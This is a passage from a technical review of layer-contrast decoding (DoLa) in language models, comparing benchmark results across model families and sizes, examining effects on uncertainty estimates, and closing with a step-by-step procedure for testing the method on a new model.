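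Da Silva and colleagues also define a measure called apathy. Each layer adds the outputs of two components, attention and a feed-forward network, to the running total that becomes the hidden state. If r is the running total and h is one of these additions, then

A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

where ‖r‖ is the length of r, and cos(r, h) is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. High apathy means that the addition barely changes the running total. If r has length 10 and h has length 2 at a right angle to it, apathy is 1 · (10 − 2) = 8. If h points the same way as r, apathy is 16.

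Apathy stays low for many layers in some model families but starts to rise earlier in others. The rise seems to begin around the layer where the top token's probability starts to grow. Da Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that predictions settle at different depths in different models, so a method tuned to one family may not suit another.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, multiplying both vectors by ten multiplies apathy by ten, although the output head's rescaling would cancel most of the effect on the prediction. This makes it hard to compare model families whose vectors differ in length. Second, apathy can rank updates wrongly. Suppose r has length 2 and h has length 10. An h pointing opposite to r reverses the running total and has an apathy of 0, while an h at a right angle to r has an apathy of −8, so the complete reversal counts as the smaller change.

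The cause of the differences is still unknown. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' layer counts, attention heads, vocabulary sizes, activation functions and context lengths and found no pattern. They also suspected the second training stage that many recent models go through, which uses higher-quality text and a lower learning rate. But in OLMo, whose developers publish intermediate versions of the model, the late rise in probability was the same before and after the second stage, and was already present after 100 billion tokens of training.

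Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and heads, the same vector sizes and the same vocabulary size, yet DoLa adds 6 points to MC1 on Llama 1 and 0.4 on Llama 2. Something about the training must therefore matter. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, Llama 1 on 1 trillion and Pythia on 300 billion, so DoLa's TruthfulQA gains appear only on the two models with the least training. However, OLMo's late rise appeared so early in training that it counts against a simple link with the amount of training. The content of the training text may matter more.

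In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, the top early-exit token already has a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained the model by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. Tied embeddings are another possible cause, since they tend to make an early exit repeat the current token. Either way, the contrast would subtract a confident but irrelevant prediction, which might also explain DoLa's large losses on FACTOR with Gemma-2-2B.

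### Why later papers report gains on the same families

In their 2026 study, Sakai and colleagues report that DoLa improves TruthfulQA scores on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. This appears to contradict Da Silva and colleagues, but the two studies disagree on only one of the benchmarks they share. The table gives DoLa's change from plain decoding in percentage points. (The Llama 3 row compares version 3 with version 3.1.)

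| | News, Da Silva and colleagues | News, Sakai and colleagues | MC2, Da Silva and colleagues | MC2, Sakai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | +4.1 | +3.5 | +11.5 | +16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +8.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +8.3 |

On FACTOR News, both studies find a gain of about 4 points on Llama 1 and almost none on the newer models. Their results differ on TruthfulQA, where leaving out the softmax can inflate the scores. Da Silva and colleagues raised Mistral's MC2 from 48.1 to 64.3 just by adding a constant to the final layer's scores, so scoring alone could explain the whole discrepancy. Other differences are less likely to matter. The plain scores are similar in both studies, which suggests similar prompts, and the choice of range had almost no effect on Mistral in either study.

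The results on FACTOR's Wiki set are harder to dismiss. Sakai and colleagues found gains of 4.0 points on Mistral, 3.5 on LLaMA-3.1-8B and 2.8 on Gemma-7B, and Da Silva and colleagues didn't test that set. Some of the gain may again come from the penalty on improbable tokens.

DoLa also had positive results when models wrote their own answers. In the ActLCD study, it raised the open-ended TruthfulQA score by 13 to 14 points on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. Da Silva and colleagues tested only ready-made answers, so their results don't rule out these gains. But if DoLa generally made these models more accurate, it should also have helped on GSM8K, where their scores changed by +0.2, −2.1 and −0.9 points, respectively. A change in how often the models decline to answer could explain both results, because it would affect TruthfulQA scores but not GSM8K scores.

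### Size and depth

Six of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers: Llama 1 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. DoLa changes their MC1 scores by anywhere from −0.3 to +6.1 points, so depth and width alone don't determine whether the method works.

The original LLaMA series is still the best evidence for the effect of size within one family. The next table shows the changes that Chuang and colleagues measured with DoLa on that series and on two other models. It omits multiple-choice TruthfulQA because of the missing softmax.

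| Change with DoLa | Layers | FACTOR News | FACTOR Wiki | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 32 | +3.7 | +3.6 | +4.0 | −0.3 | +13.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 40 | +1.4 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 60 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +1.7 | +17.4 |
| LLaMA-65B | 80 | +2.6 | +0.2 | +2.4 | +2.8 | +14.4 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.8 | −0.3 | +19.4 |
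| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | −18.8 | −10.7 | – | – | – |

As model size increases, the gain rises on GSM8K, shrinks almost to nothing on FACTOR Wiki and follows no clear trend on the other three benchmarks. The gain on GSM8K may be smaller for LLaMA-7B because that model solves only about one problem in ten and has few wrong answers that a better choice of token would correct.

We can't separate the effect of depth from that of size in these results, because the larger LLaMA models are also deeper. The search range differs too, since on FACTOR DoLa searches the bottom half of the layers in the 7B model but only the bottom quarter in the 65B model. Isolating the effect of depth would require models with the same training data and number of parameters but different numbers of layers.

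The newer families don't show a consistent effect of size either. On FACTOR, DoLa's effect changes from +0.6 points in the small model to −1.1 in the large one for Llama 2, from +0.3 to +1.0 for Llama 3, and from −0.8 to +0.2 for Qwen 2. One point is about ten items, so all of these could be noise.

DoLa can help models outside the LLaMA family. With it, MPT-7B's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 37.3 to 53.4 per cent. "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so fewer refusals would have lowered that share, and refusals probably don't explain the gain. The changes on the other tasks were smaller, and the GSM8K score fell slightly.

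GPT-2 Medium, by far the smallest of these models, did much worse with DoLa. Its FACTOR accuracy fell from 41.0 to 22.2 per cent on News and from 31.6 to 20.9 per cent on Wiki. Both DoLa scores are below chance. All three TruthfulQA measures also fell, though MC1 and MC2 fell by less than a point.

GPT-2's collapse under DoLa doesn't prove that layer contrast needs a large model. Faulty early exits fit the collapse better than Chuang and colleagues' suggestion that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ much. If the layers hardly differed, the contrast should be weak, and a weak contrast wouldn't wipe out everything the model had learned. GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings. The DoLa paper excludes layer 0 for MPT-7B because that model also ties them, but doesn't mention doing so for GPT-2. Gera and colleagues got useful contrasts from GPT-2 with trained output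 heads, although not on factual questions.

### Models with a separate encoder

Sun and colleagues tested DoLa on a different architecture, the encoder-decoder model FLAN-T5, in four sizes. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or ending with a given phrase. It measures how well a model follows instructions, not factual accuracy. Their variant of DoLa keeps the final logits and searches every even-numbered decoder layer.

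| | Decoder layers | Plain | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Small | 8 | 20.4 | 22.9 |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 12 | 26.4 | 23.0 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 24 | 26.9 | 26.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 24 | 28.8 | 25.3 |

DoLa improves only the smallest model, the opposite of what we would expect from the GPT-2 result. The Large and XL models have the same number of layers, but DoLa lowers one model's score by 0.1 points and the other's by 3.5.

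Sun and colleagues attribute the mixed results to unstable early exits. In the earlier example, from the Large model, the required word "lacking" ranked 192nd at layer 2, 5,585th at layer 8, 108th at layer 20, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer. Whether the contrast helps therefore depends on which early layer is chosen.

Some of the losses are due to the benchmark itself. One prompt asks for a blog post about a hockey team that ends with "Naomi thanks you for reading". The plain XL model wrote only that sentence, which passes the check. With DoLa, it wrote a short post about the team but left out the ending, which fails. GPT-4, as judge, scored DoLa's answer 7.5 and the plain model's 5.5.

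### What happens to the model's confidence

A contrast can also change how certain a model appears, which matters when a system uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers a person should check. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) compared nine decoding methods by how well those probabilities identify bad outputs in question answering, summarisation, translation and programming.

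Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, ranks outputs by uncertainty, discards the most uncertain first, and compares the resulting quality with that of a perfect ranking, which would score 100. It doesn't directly measure factual accuracy, so a method can score well while giving fewer correct answers. The table gives averages over seven combinations of task and quality metric, with uncertainty measured by either the probability of the whole output or the average entropy of the next-token distributions.

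| Plain / DoLa | Output probability | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 24.6 / 23.4 | 18.9 / 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (RLHF) | 23.6 / 19.7 | 22.4 / 18.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 30.5 / 30.8 | 26.8 / 25.4 |

(The Llama 2 figures are averages of the published task scores, which don't match the averages printed in the paper.)

DoLa lowers five of the six averages. It also makes the models look more certain, reducing average entropy on TriviaQA from 0.80 to 0.41 for Llama 3 and from 0.44 to 0.26 for Zephyr. Hashimoto and colleagues say the contrast distorts the distribution, but the plausibility constraint also lowers entropy by removing unlikely tokens, and they don't test the constraint by itself.

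DoLa also seems to change very little in Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. On every task, the share of distinct words in Zephyr's outputs is the same with and without DoLa to within 0.002. But DoLa made Llama 3's outputs noticeably more repetitive. So although DoLa had no effect on the base Llama 3 model in multiple-choice tests, it may still change a fine-tuned version's writing.

SLED's very poor result in the same study, a ratio of −12.7 on TriviaQA against 63.0 for plain decoding, is probably a scoring error. The uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the output's probability, which can't fall below zero, yet SLED's average is about −1,721. The scores must have been computed from numbers that weren't log-probabilities, which is the same kind of mistake as leaving out DoLa's softmax.

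### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Evidence on newer kinds of model is limited. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, the ActLCD study found that DoLa raised scores by 0.3 to 2.3 points on three benchmarks but lowered the GSM8K score by 4.2. The SLED paper reports gains for SLED on Mixtral and on GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model that also reasons at length before it answers. Neither result shows much about how DoLa performs on reasoning models. Those models may write thousands of tokens before answering, so a contrast that disturbs even a few tokens could do more damage than it does in a one-line answer.

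### How to test a new model

With results this uneven, anyone who wants to use layer contrast on a new model needs to test it on that model. The following procedure puts the cheapest checks first:

1. **Measure the early exits.** Run a few hundred prompts from the intended task and compute the entropy of each layer's early-exit distribution. Compare it with the maximum, which is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size (about 11.8 for Llama 3). A layer close to the maximum can't contribute much. Check that the code rescales the hidden states before it applies the output matrix, and that the early layers don't simply repeat the current token.

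2. **Follow the right and wrong answers through the layers.** For questions with a known wrong answer, take the first token where the two answers differ and record both log-probabilities at every layer. Subtract each layer's values from the final layer's, and count how many of the model's mistakes this would correct and how many correct predictions it would spoil. If no layer corrects more than it spoils, there is little point in continuing.

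3. **Fix the scoring before comparing methods.** For ready-made answers, apply the final softmax, set α to 0 and report the average log-probability per token as well as the total. For written answers, use the same prompt and repetition penalty for every method, and count refusals separately.

4. **Choose the range on held-out questions.** Include plain decoding among the options, so that the search can conclude that no range helps. Keep the test questions out of this step.

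5. **Run the controls on the test questions.** Compare the method with plain decoding, with layer 0 (or the lowest usable layer if the embeddings are tied), with one fixed layer chosen on the held-out questions, and with a random layer drawn once per question. If the fixed layer does as well as the per-token rule, use the fixed layer.

6. **Add a constant as a check on the scoring.** For ready-made answers, add the same number to all of the plain model's logits and score the answers again. With correct scoring, nothing changes. If accuracy moves, the code is rewarding answer length, and the results from step 5 are unreliable.

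7. **Count the questions that changed.** Suppose the method corrects 60 answers and spoils 40. Coin flips over those 100 questions would typically produce a difference of about 10, so a net gain of 20 is only just large enough to take seriously.
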